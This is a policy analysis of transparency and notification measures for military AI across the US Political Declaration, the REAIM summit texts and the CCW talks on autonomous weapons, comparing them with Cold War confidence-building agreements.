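The November version dropped the word "publish" from the first of these. The February wording would have required governments to make public the principles their forces follow, which is close to what UNIDIR's researchers had recommended in 2020 for decision-support software. The November version partly makes up for this with a promise to release "appropriate information" on implementation, but each government can decide what is appropriate.

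The February practices also included discussing how to apply the text to exports of military AI. Nothing else in either version came as close to the subject of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but this practice would not have required states to report their exports.

The most widely noticed change was the removal of the nuclear clause. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) explains that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. The United States later pursued the same principle directly with China, and in November 2024 the two countries publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks. The revision also moved the commitment to continue discussions to the closing promises, though Depp thinks it was dropped.

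### Measures for a state's own forces

All ten measures concern what a government does inside its own armed forces. Suppose a navy that has endorsed the Declaration plans to send ten autonomous patrol boats to a disputed reef. The Declaration asks it to have lawyers review the boats, senior officials oversee their development and deployment, and engineers test them for a clearly defined use. The navy should also train the people who operate the boats or approve their use, try to remove unintended bias from the software, and be able to switch off a boat that behaves in unintended ways. It could do all of this without telling the neighbour that also claims the reef, which would then first learn of the boats from its radar.

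One measure does say that developers should work with methods, data sources and documents that are "transparent" to a state's "relevant defense personnel". Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army on the law of war, go through the text clause by clause in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They say the measure does not require that anyone outside a country's defence establishment be able to understand or audit the material. Depp considers the new wording a stronger commitment to accountability. That may be true within an army, but the wording gives a rival no access to the material.

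The measure on senior officials could have provided a natural moment for notice. As an example of such oversight, Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which, with some exceptions, requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. By the second review, officials know what the weapon does and that units are about to receive it, so a government could tell its neighbours with little extra work. Such notice would cover the arrival of a new type of weapon, as the Vienna Document's rule on demonstrations does, but not later decisions to send it to a particular border.

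The measures also do not cover incident notification. If a software fault sent one of the ten boats towards a foreign frigate, the navy should be able to detect the fault and deactivate the boat, but the Declaration does not call on it to warn the frigate or explain the fault afterwards.

The Declaration's scope would also be too broad for a general notification rule. Steene and Jenks stress that "military AI capabilities" include software for payroll, recruitment and promotions as well as weapons. That scope suits advice on testing and training, which any software may need, but a notification rule would have to be narrower. UNIDIR, for example, refers to "certain" AI-enabled exercises.

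### What states promise to publish and discuss

The closing promises contain the only clauses under which outsiders would learn anything.

| Promise | Who would learn | What they would learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the commitment public | Anyone | That the state has endorsed the Declaration | No date |
| Release appropriate information on implementation | Not specified | Whatever the state thinks appropriate | No date |
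| Continue discussions | Other endorsing states | How states develop, deploy and use military AI | No timetable |
| Promote the measures more widely | Other states | What the measures are | No timetable |

The promise to release information is the most useful for disclosure, but a government could fulfil it with a single press statement. The declaration sets no standard form, names no recipient and, unlike the Vienna Document, provides no procedure for asking a state to clarify what it has published. Steene and Jenks comment on each of the ten measures but do not explain what "appropriate information" might include.

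A government that takes the promise seriously might publish its testing rules, the ranks of the officers who must approve an autonomous weapon, and the number of staff it has trained. A rival would learn from this how careful the country's forces are in general, but not whether fifty drones near the rival's border were taking part in an exercise.

The discussions could go further, because they are meant to cover how states deploy and use AI. An official might describe an upcoming exercise at a meeting, but would not have to.

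Endorsing states also agreed to "establish additional measures" that they find appropriate. They could therefore add advance notification without drafting a new declaration, perhaps starting with exercises in which armed autonomous systems operate near another country's forces. No such addition appears in the public accounts of their later work.

### The comparison with Cold War agreements

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the Declaration the most comprehensive confidence-building measure for military AI that a group of states has agreed to. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, Kahn (2024) compares it with two agreements that, unlike the Declaration, require notice: the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Helsinki Final Act, which covers advance notification of troop movements. She argues that such measures worked in the Cold War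 because there were several, each dealing with a different part of the same problem, and that the Declaration can be one of a similar set.

Kahn compares the purposes of the Helsinki rule and the Declaration, but the two provide different information. The Helsinki rule gave governments three weeks' notice of a particular manoeuvre, whereas the Declaration would at most let them know that another country tests its software carefully. Careful testing can still prevent misunderstandings, since a drone that works properly is less likely to stray over a border. Kahn considers this the most important way the Declaration reduces risk. But a rival is reassured only if it believes the testing took place, and the Declaration has no inspections or regular reports to support that belief.

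She wants further agreements on particular uses of AI and a way to measure countries' progress on the principles. Measuring progress would require states to report comparable facts about their forces, which they have not promised to do.

### The March 2024 meeting and its working groups

The State Department held the first plenary meeting on the declaration on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, counts 161 participants from 60 countries and 54 endorsing states. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 endorsing states attended, including the United States, and 14 other countries came as observers. Admitting observers made the meeting slightly more useful as a channel for information, because governments could hear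 the discussions without first endorsing the declaration.

Participants set up three working groups to run until a second plenary in 2025. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and the care personnel should take. Austria alone led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias. The published descriptions of the assurance group's task do not include what a state should tell others after a system fails, although that group would have been the obvious place to discuss it.

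The best-documented example of information-sharing was a presentation of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of guidance for officials. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, took delegates through it and answered questions. He later said that allies had welcomed the Pentagon's willingness to share such materials openly, and they may well have found the toolkit useful for their own programmes. However, it was already online, and it explains how to manage AI projects without disclosing what any force plans to do.

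American officials hoped states would share more in private. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Breaking Defense that the process let governments discuss their difficulties with military AI among themselves. Because these discussions were private, a rival that did not take part would have learned little from them.

The activities changed little over the following months. In November 2023 the U.S. State Department (2023) had promised best practices, expert exchanges and capacity-building (helping other countries develop skills and institutions). UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the programme for a UN side event in October 2024, lists the same three. SIPRI adds that the working groups were to help develop technical standards. None of these accounts mentions exchanging exercise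 plans, deployment notices or incident reports.

### Who endorsed it and who stayed out

Kahn reports that 31 countries had endorsed the revised text when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it at the start of November 2023, and 49 by January 2024. They came from all five of the UN's regional groups and included Singapore and Malawi as well as close American allies. The latest published count, from SIPRI, is 58 countries at the end of 2024.

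China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among the states absent from the March 2024 meeting, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. A sceptic quoted in the article dismissed the meeting as "information sharing not policymaking" and pointed out that the countries with the most worrying military AI were missing. The second complaint is the more serious one for confidence-building, just as Russia's absence would be a serious problem for any OSCE exchange.

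Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cites analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a Chinese analyst explained China's refusal to sign a later summit text in 2026 by pointing to vague terms such as "responsible use" and a fear that the framework would entrench Western technological dominance. The same objections would apply to the Political Declaration, which has "responsible" in its title and grew out of Pentagon policy.

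Russia's reasons are harder to establish. The organisers had not invited it to the summit where the United States launched the Declaration. When Russia opposed a related UN resolution in 2024, it complained that the terms were unclear and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states, according to SIPRI. It could make the same objections to the Declaration. Fear of disclosure probably does not explain either country's absence, because a state could endorse the text and reveal almost nothing.

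### Critics who wanted limits

On the day the declaration's first version appeared, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an "inadequate response" to the risks of lethal autonomous weapons. An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine the treaty. Reporting duties would not have answered this objection, since a government can announce a weapon that the campaign wants to ban.

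A commentary by CNAS (2023), the think tank behind the two proposals on encounters at sea, supported the Declaration and urged the United States to recruit its allies. The version on Lawfare argues that the United States was publicly committing to norms before it developed the weapons, when engineers could still design systems to meet those norms. This is a reasonable case for stating principles early, but outsiders would still need later information to check whether the engineers had followed them.

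Depp argues that talks among countries that already agree record an existing norm without changing anyone's behaviour. He wanted American diplomats to approach undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and to win over Norway and the Philippines, which had not signed by March 2024.

### The halt after January 2025

CNAS warned in 2023 that without significant American effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine". According to Just Security's February 2026 article *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped with the change to the Trump administration in January 2025. The article mentions only one plenary, so the second, planned for 2025, appears not to have taken place. It does not report that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement.

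The halt was part of a wider change in US policy. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a move from multilateral leadership under President Biden to a more isolationist position under President Trump. Just Security reports that the military AI strategy released in January 2026 by the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" and permits "any lawful use" of AI. In late 2025 the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported its predecessor.

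The UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI listed the Declaration among existing initiatives, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The report also recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the discussion and weaken more inclusive efforts.

An endorsing state can still publish information on its own, since that promise never depended on the meetings, but the working groups need someone to convene them. Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who helped to propose the autonomous incidents agreement in 2021, suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of the capacity-building. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, they argue that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should lead this work whether or not the United States and China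 take much part.

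## What the REAIM summits say about sharing information

Horowitz and Kahn want the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) to take over some of the Political Declaration's work. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023, and governments, companies, academics and campaign groups attend. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a short, non-binding text. The 2023 text does not mention confidence-building measures, the 2024 text mentions them once, and the 2026 text has a paragraph on them with four examples. None of the texts includes a pledge by governments to announce exercises or deployments. About 60 states endorsed each of the first two texts, but the official list for the 2026 text has only 45 and does not include the United States or China.

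### The Call to Action of 2023

Some 2,000 delegates met in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Four of the 25 paragraphs in the text produced there (REAIM, 2023) concern information that states might share. Endorsing governments see a need to exchange more lessons on reducing risk. They "promote the exchange of good practices and lessons learnt among states" so that each can better understand the others' policies. They also want states, companies, academics and civil society to exchange information on responsible AI, and encourage states to share knowledge to build skills.

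A government could do all of this by sending an official to a conference to explain its AI strategy. The introduction lists unintended escalation as a concern, but the text has no measure for warning a rival or explaining an accident. Governments could even exchange lessons without revealing that anything went wrong. For example, a navy could describe how it now tests its steering software without mentioning that one of its boats had nearly hit a ferry.

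The text's provisions on companies allow for national security and commercial secrets. There is no such exception in the passages on sharing between states, probably because they are too loosely worded to need one.

### The Blueprint for Action of 2024

Confidence-building measures first appear in the Blueprint for Action, which governments endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. The endorsing states encourage consultations, the exchange of information on good practices and lessons learned, and the development of "trust and confidence building measures and appropriate risk reduction measures" (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024).

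The Blueprint gives no examples of confidence-building measures. Reuters reported from Seoul that the summit's work included laying out how states could take such measures, but the Blueprint only mentions them. Governments "commit" to further discussions on responsible AI, cooperation on capacity-building, and continued dialogue, but they only "encourage" confidence-building measures.

The Blueprint lists exercises, between training programmes and cyber security, among the ways to ensure that armed forces use AI responsibly. This reference does not concern announcing manoeuvres to neighbouring states.

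One passage could still help someone drafting a notification rule, because it lists five uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. UNIDIR's 2025 road map did not specify which "certain" AI-enabled exercises states should announce. The list narrows the choice by excluding payroll and maintenance, but it is still too broad to serve as a trigger for notification, since a headquarters may use decision-support software in almost any exercise.

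### The Pathways to Action of 2026

Pathways to Action, the text from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, contains the most on confidence-building. It invites states and others to "undertake confidence-building measures on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" to reduce misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation.

The text then gives four examples. States could share "appropriate information" on their policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. They could hold joint seminars, workshops and tabletop exercises, and exchange lessons learned. They could explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence. They could also consider crisis-communication arrangements.

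"Undertake" is a stronger verb than "encourage", but the text only invites states to undertake these things, so a state that endorses it has not promised to do any of them. Information sharing and visits are also subject to national security, and states need only "explore" the visits and "consider" the crisis arrangements.

The visits resemble the Vienna Document's rules on contacts, but they would take foreign officers to a site instead of an exercise. A visit would give no notice of a later deployment, and neither would the military talks on UNIDIR's list. Crisis communication is closer to the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, and would help only after a deployment had caused alarm.

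Incident reporting appears among the recommendations for each state's own forces. Armed forces should keep audit trails, with "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned", and consider clear procedures for investigations. Governments should also name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, whose work would include international cooperation. Directories of contact points are also mentioned, but as a way to build capacity.

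Together these make up most of an incident notification system. If a drone crossed a border by mistake, its army would have a log of the fault, an officer responsible for AI would see the report, and a directory might list that officer's counterpart across the border. But the text does not call on anyone to notify the other country.

| | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
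| Confidence-building measures | None | General encouragement | Voluntary, with four examples |
| Information between states | Good practices, lessons and national policies | Good practices and lessons | Policies, oversight, and methods for legal review and risk assessment |
| Incidents | None | None | Reporting within each state |
| Crisis communication | None | None | States consider arrangements |
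| Visits | None | None | To facilities, where feasible |
| Advance notice of exercises or deployments | None | None | None |

The four examples in the Pathways are not exhaustive, so two endorsing states could agree to announce drone exercises to each other and describe this as carrying out the text.

### What the Global Commission recommended

The Dutch government launched an advisory body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), at the 2023 summit. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and its 17 other members included Michael Horowitz and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Commission met in five regions and published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025.

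The report makes five core recommendations. States should base military AI on international law and ethical principles, and adopt national policies that keep people responsible for a system throughout its life. They should conclude a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They should set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts to spread knowledge.

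Yun's foreword stresses transparency, but none of the five core recommendations is a rule on notifying other states. The permanent dialogue would matter most for notification because it would give governments a regular chance to ask about one another's forces, as the Incidents at Sea meetings did for the American and Soviet navies.

The Pathways "take note" of the report but adopt only part of it. They include its recommendations on law and human responsibility but not the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue or the expert network, according to Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore.

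Harjani and Liu are not surprised by the omission, because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they use them. All of these states voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk. The omission is still a retreat, since the Blueprint had called human control over nuclear weapons "especially crucial". On the dialogue and the network, they think governments are wary of paying for new bodies. Delegates in UNIDIR's 2024 survey showed similar reluctance, ranking a new expert group last.

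This comparison is a little severe about the network, because the Pathways do suggest regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs, which could serve some of the same purposes, though without a central body. The loss of the permanent dialogue is more serious for confidence-building, because the text replaces it with workshops and seminars that nobody has a duty to hold.

Ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom commented on the Commission's work before publication, and all six countries later endorsed the Pathways.

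### The session on confidence-building measures

The summit in A Coruña had a roundtable on developing confidence-building measures for military AI, scheduled for 50 minutes on 4 February (REAIM, 2026). The speakers were Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Lauren Kahn, and Pawan Anand, an Indian major general. Liu, who co-wrote the RSIS commentary, moderated.

The speakers suited the subject, since China, the United States and India are among the countries whose rivalries such measures would need to ease. None of the three countries endorsed the summit's text. Another roundtable, on transparency and exchanges of information, took place at the same time, so delegates interested in notification had to choose between them.

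The programme gives only titles and names, and Liu's commentary three weeks later does not describe the discussion. Neither does the account from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), the think tank that serves as the Commission's secretariat. HCSS (2026) mentions a separate closed-door meeting where participants from France, Britain, Singapore and other countries looked for practical ways to cooperate. It lists "shared implementation challenges" as a topic but reports no agreement to exchange anything specific.

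### How many states endorsed each text

Counts of the 2026 endorsements differ mainly because governments kept joining after the summit. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 states attending had signed as of the closing day, 5 February. Harjani and Liu counted 40 on 26 February, while HCSS wrote of "more than 40". The Spanish foreign ministry's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names "as of today" but gives no date.

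Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. At the end of the summit, Hoekstra (2023) said in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* that more than 60 had. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a figure of 61 for the Seoul summit in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

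| Summit | Attendance | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | People from more than 80 countries | 57 to more than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 states | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 states | 45 | No | No |

Waldersee writes that China signed neither of the earlier texts. That appears to be a mistake, because Reuters named China among the 2023 signatories in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, and Just Security and RSIS also say China signed that year.

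For confidence-building, which states endorsed the Pathways matters more than how many did. Of the 45 on the Spanish list, 32 belong to the OSCE and so already have the Vienna Document. The list includes Pakistan but not India, Armenia but not Azerbaijan, and Ukraine but not Russia.

Greece and Türkiye are an exception, since both endorsed the text and their forces have a long history of tense encounters over the Aegean Sea. If one proposed a crisis line or an exchange of notices about uncrewed aircraft, the other could hardly object that it had never accepted the idea of such measures.

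### Why governments held back

Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments might all be safer if they accepted restrictions, but each fears that its adversaries will not keep to them. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

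Harjani and Liu also blame lost momentum. The summit was due in the second half of 2025 but slipped to February 2026. By then, a dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland had further strained transatlantic relations. Harjani and Liu reject the idea that a parallel UN process drew states away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions too.

Neither Waldersee nor RSIS quotes an American or Chinese official on why the two countries stayed out. China had recommended working through the UN as early as 2023, even as it signed the Call to Action. According to Geopolitechs, a Chinese analyst, Jin, thinks both countries stayed out because military AI is so secret that other states could not easily verify compliance with any rules, and because it changes too fast for rules to keep up.

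Those reasons would better explain refusing a treaty with inspections than refusing to endorse the Pathways, a text that has no rules to verify and lets each government decide what to share. The two powers may have been more concerned about what such texts would lead to, or may have seen little to gain from them. The second explanation fits the Trump administration's wider retreat from multilateral work on military AI.

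### Do broad texts lead to concrete measures?

The organisers have presented the texts as steps towards something more definite. In the closing speech at the Seoul summit, the host called the Blueprint "our foundation" and promised to turn its principles into concrete actions (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Spain's website for the 2026 summit likewise describes the texts from The Hague and Seoul as groundwork for implementation (REAIM).

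The wording of the summit texts gives this view some support. They did not mention confidence-building at first, but within three years they had a paragraph on it that includes visits and crisis communication. European history is also encouraging, since the modest Helsinki commitments led to the stricter Stockholm rules.

However, the Helsinki text already set a troop threshold and a notice period, which later negotiators could tighten. REAIM has no equivalent. Governments would have to agree that autonomous drone exercises call for notice at all before they could bargain over whether to give 21 or 42 days.

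Critics complained from the start that the texts let governments look responsible while committing to little. Human rights experts and academics objected in 2023 that the Call to Action was not legally binding and did not deal with concerns such as AI-guided drones. Harjani argued in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the Blueprint could not advance governance unless states put resources behind it. The Blueprint had no guidance on implementation and no institution to carry it out.

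Harjani proposed working groups on particular subjects, each under one of the Seoul summit's five co-hosts: Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Harjani also suggested that states that had endorsed the Blueprint could pay for the Global Commission to support the work. One of the working groups could have drafted a standard form for notifying exercises or incidents, though Harjani did not propose this. The Pathways created no working groups. Harjani and Liu now think any future summit may need to move away from outcome documents and focus on putting safeguards into practice.

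Little evidence suggests that the REAIM texts have displaced a concrete notification scheme, since no government is known to have proposed one at the summits. More likely, the texts took up time that could have gone to practical work. Officials spent three years agreeing that they might share information about their policies, and they could have spent some of that time testing a reporting form between two or three willing countries.

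The evidence is mixed on whether governments withdrew their endorsements because the texts became more specific. Afina's remark suggests that they did, but the Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action and kept about the same number of supporters, although it lost China. By 2026 the wording had changed again, but so had American policy and transatlantic relations, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

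### Prospects for a fourth summit

The summit in A Coruña closed without any indication of another in 2027, according to Harjani and Liu. But the Pathways address "upcoming REAIM hosts", so the drafters expected the series to continue. In late June, *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (Ndege, 2026) pointed to Nairobi as the next venue for the debate, which suggests that Kenya may host a fourth summit.

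Kenya would be a natural host, since it co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Pathways. But many African governments are concerned about armed groups, so delegates at a summit there might spend less time on notices between states than on incident reporting or help with training.

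## Transparency measures in UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments have discussed transparency on the record in two UN settings. A group of government experts meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The General Assembly in New York has also passed resolutions on military AI since 2024.

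The Geneva group's draft of December 2025 encourages states to exchange information on how their lawyers review new weapons, but it has no clause on announcing exercises or deployments. In November 2026 the Convention's members gave the group two more years to write an international instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. That leaves open an old dispute over whether transparency measures would support a treaty or replace one.

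### Measures alongside a treaty, or instead of one

The expert group's chair scheduled discussion of confidence-building measures for the group's March 2023 and March 2024 sessions. As Puscas points out, states with very different aims supported these measures, but each did so in a way that suited its position on a treaty.

Governments that wanted a treaty were wary of transparency measures. In a 2022 road map towards a new protocol, a group of states stressed that these measures should not substitute for binding rules. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, made the same point in a working paper. Pakistan went further in its March 2023 treaty proposal, arguing that transparency measures have meaning only when legal rules are in place, and that they complement those rules but do not replace them.

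Pakistan's argument has some merit. Suppose a government tells its neighbours that the drones on its border select human targets by themselves. The notice is honest and alarming, but without a rule against this, the neighbours have no agreed ground for objecting. A rule would let them point to a promise the government had broken.

Other governments treated the measures as goals in themselves. A Russian working paper from July 2022 mentioned only their role in regional and global collective security. Türkiye told the group in March 2023 that it should proceed step by step and prioritize confidence-building measures, which would create the right conditions for progress.

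Two days later the United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not adequately meet the need for such measures. It added that the measures did not rule out a treaty, and that states would still need them to implement one.

The British argument is sound, at least on notification. Even if a treaty banned weapons from choosing human targets, a state could still gather fifty lawful drones near a border without explaining why. The objection to putting transparency measures first is political. The Convention's members decide by consensus and have few meeting days, so a government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can offer voluntary measures and then say that the work is done.

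Türkiye's later statements show why treaty supporters worried about this. According to an automatic UN transcript, its delegate said in September 2026 that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one, and called this Türkiye's consistent position. If so, Türkiye never meant the steps it recommended in 2023 to lead to a treaty.

### What the draft would have states share

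In 2023 the Convention's members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and "other possible measures". This mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a first draft in 2024 and revised it over the next two years.

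Most of the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* deals with lawful use: which attacks are forbidden, how people keep control, and how armies test weapons and train operators. Only one clause concerns information sharing between states, and it encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

In a legal review, government lawyers check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Under this clause, an air force lawyer might tell foreign colleagues that reviewers attend test flights and review a drone again after any major software update, but not tell them which drones had passed.

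The draft also requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight. A drone that strayed over a border and hurt nobody would probably not qualify, even though the neighbouring state would want an explanation. Even if the drone had killed someone, the clause would not require its owner to share the report with the neighbour.

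The draft also says that commanders should restrict the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, how long it operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it can make by itself. These limits would be useful in notifications. A neighbouring state that knew a group of drones would stay inside a ten-kilometre square for six hours could more easily tell a patrol from an attack. Governments that followed the draft would have these limits on file before each operation, but the draft does not call on them to share any.

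One clause of the draft would let states keep small numbers of otherwise forbidden autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In informal consultations in January 2026, a participant observed that the draft borrowed this exception from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions but left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

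The Convention's purpose, to limit suffering in war, probably explains part of the omission. The diplomats and lawyers who work on the Convention think mainly about attacks. Advance notice of an exercise is a peacetime measure to prevent war, so they may see it as a subject for other bodies.

The group was also short of time because its mandate ended in 2026, and at the January consultations the chair urged delegations not to suggest new ideas. UNODA (2026) lists five working papers for that year, only two of them from governments (Egypt and Türkiye).

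### The last week of drafting

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate, records governments' views on the two clauses most closely related to transparency.

The British delegate said that the clause on legal reviews was valuable mainly for the exchange of practice, which could give other countries confidence in reviewers' standards. The United Kingdom thought nothing would be lost by keeping the duty to review weapons close to existing law. As in 2023, it asked for little new law and more contact between states.

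Part of the discussion on incidents was about whether the text should refer to "internal" mechanisms. Peru said it could accept a broader text that referred only to effective mechanisms. Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate violations does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique supported internal mechanisms and wanted each state to decide how to run them. Without the word "internal", the clause would have been compatible with a joint investigation or a report to another government, but would not have required either.

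Utrecht University, speaking also for a law institute in the Asia-Pacific region, proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. It meant this to preserve the idea of traceability if governments could not agree on the word itself.

The United Kingdom wanted to drop "traceable" and refer only to explainability, because it considered the two closely related. The difference matters when one country has to explain an accident to another, because an engineer may be able to explain in general how a drone chooses its route but would need a log to explain why it turned east on a particular night.

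On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The December draft contained nothing close to such a requirement, but Türkiye was guarding against a later reading of the text. This suggests that some governments would examine any disclosure clause carefully.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. The following week, In den Bosch presented the result to the committee preparing the Convention's review conference. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes the chair's summary of the agreed elements: a description of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human control and judgement, measures to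 reduce risk, and accountability. The summary does not mention notices or exchanges between states.

Austria told the same committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but that it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

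### A definition that suits notices badly

The report gives governments an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which earlier proposals for registers and notices lacked. Paragraph 25 describes it as a combination of weapons and technological components, working together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

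The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This would help with a register like the one Egel proposed for the OSCE, because an army could not leave out an air defence gun that can fire without its crew just because the crew normally approves every shot.

The description would be harder to use as a trigger for notices. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new words mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

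Modern forces increasingly link many sensors and weapons in one network. One radar may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so Sari concludes that it is not always possible to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. A headquarters that had to announce the deployment of such a weapon would not know whether to include the radar and the computer.

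In other ways the description is too narrow. It covers only systems that can kill, so it excludes an unarmed reconnaissance drone with AI navigation, which is Miotto's main example of a machine that might alarm a neighbour. The chair's explanation also implies that the description excludes a weapon if officers have chosen the particular formation it will attack. Foreign observers who saw the weapon take off could not know whether officers had made that choice.

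The description can still serve its purpose, which is to settle where rules on lawful attacks apply. The chair called it a working characterisation, and Sari expects the open questions to return in any negotiations.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiating on the basis of the group's draft grew in the year before the conference. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025. By the end of the March 2026 session, the number had passed 70, partly because a group of African states had joined (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

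Under a consensus rule, a few states can block a proposal that most others support. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, but the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

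The American and Russian positions on human control also matter for transparency. According to Varella, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In September, Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important but that each state should choose its own form of it.

Egel and Favaro wanted governments to tell one another how they keep their weapons under human control. Such an exchange would be difficult to set up because one major power rejects the term "human control" and another considers the details its own affair.

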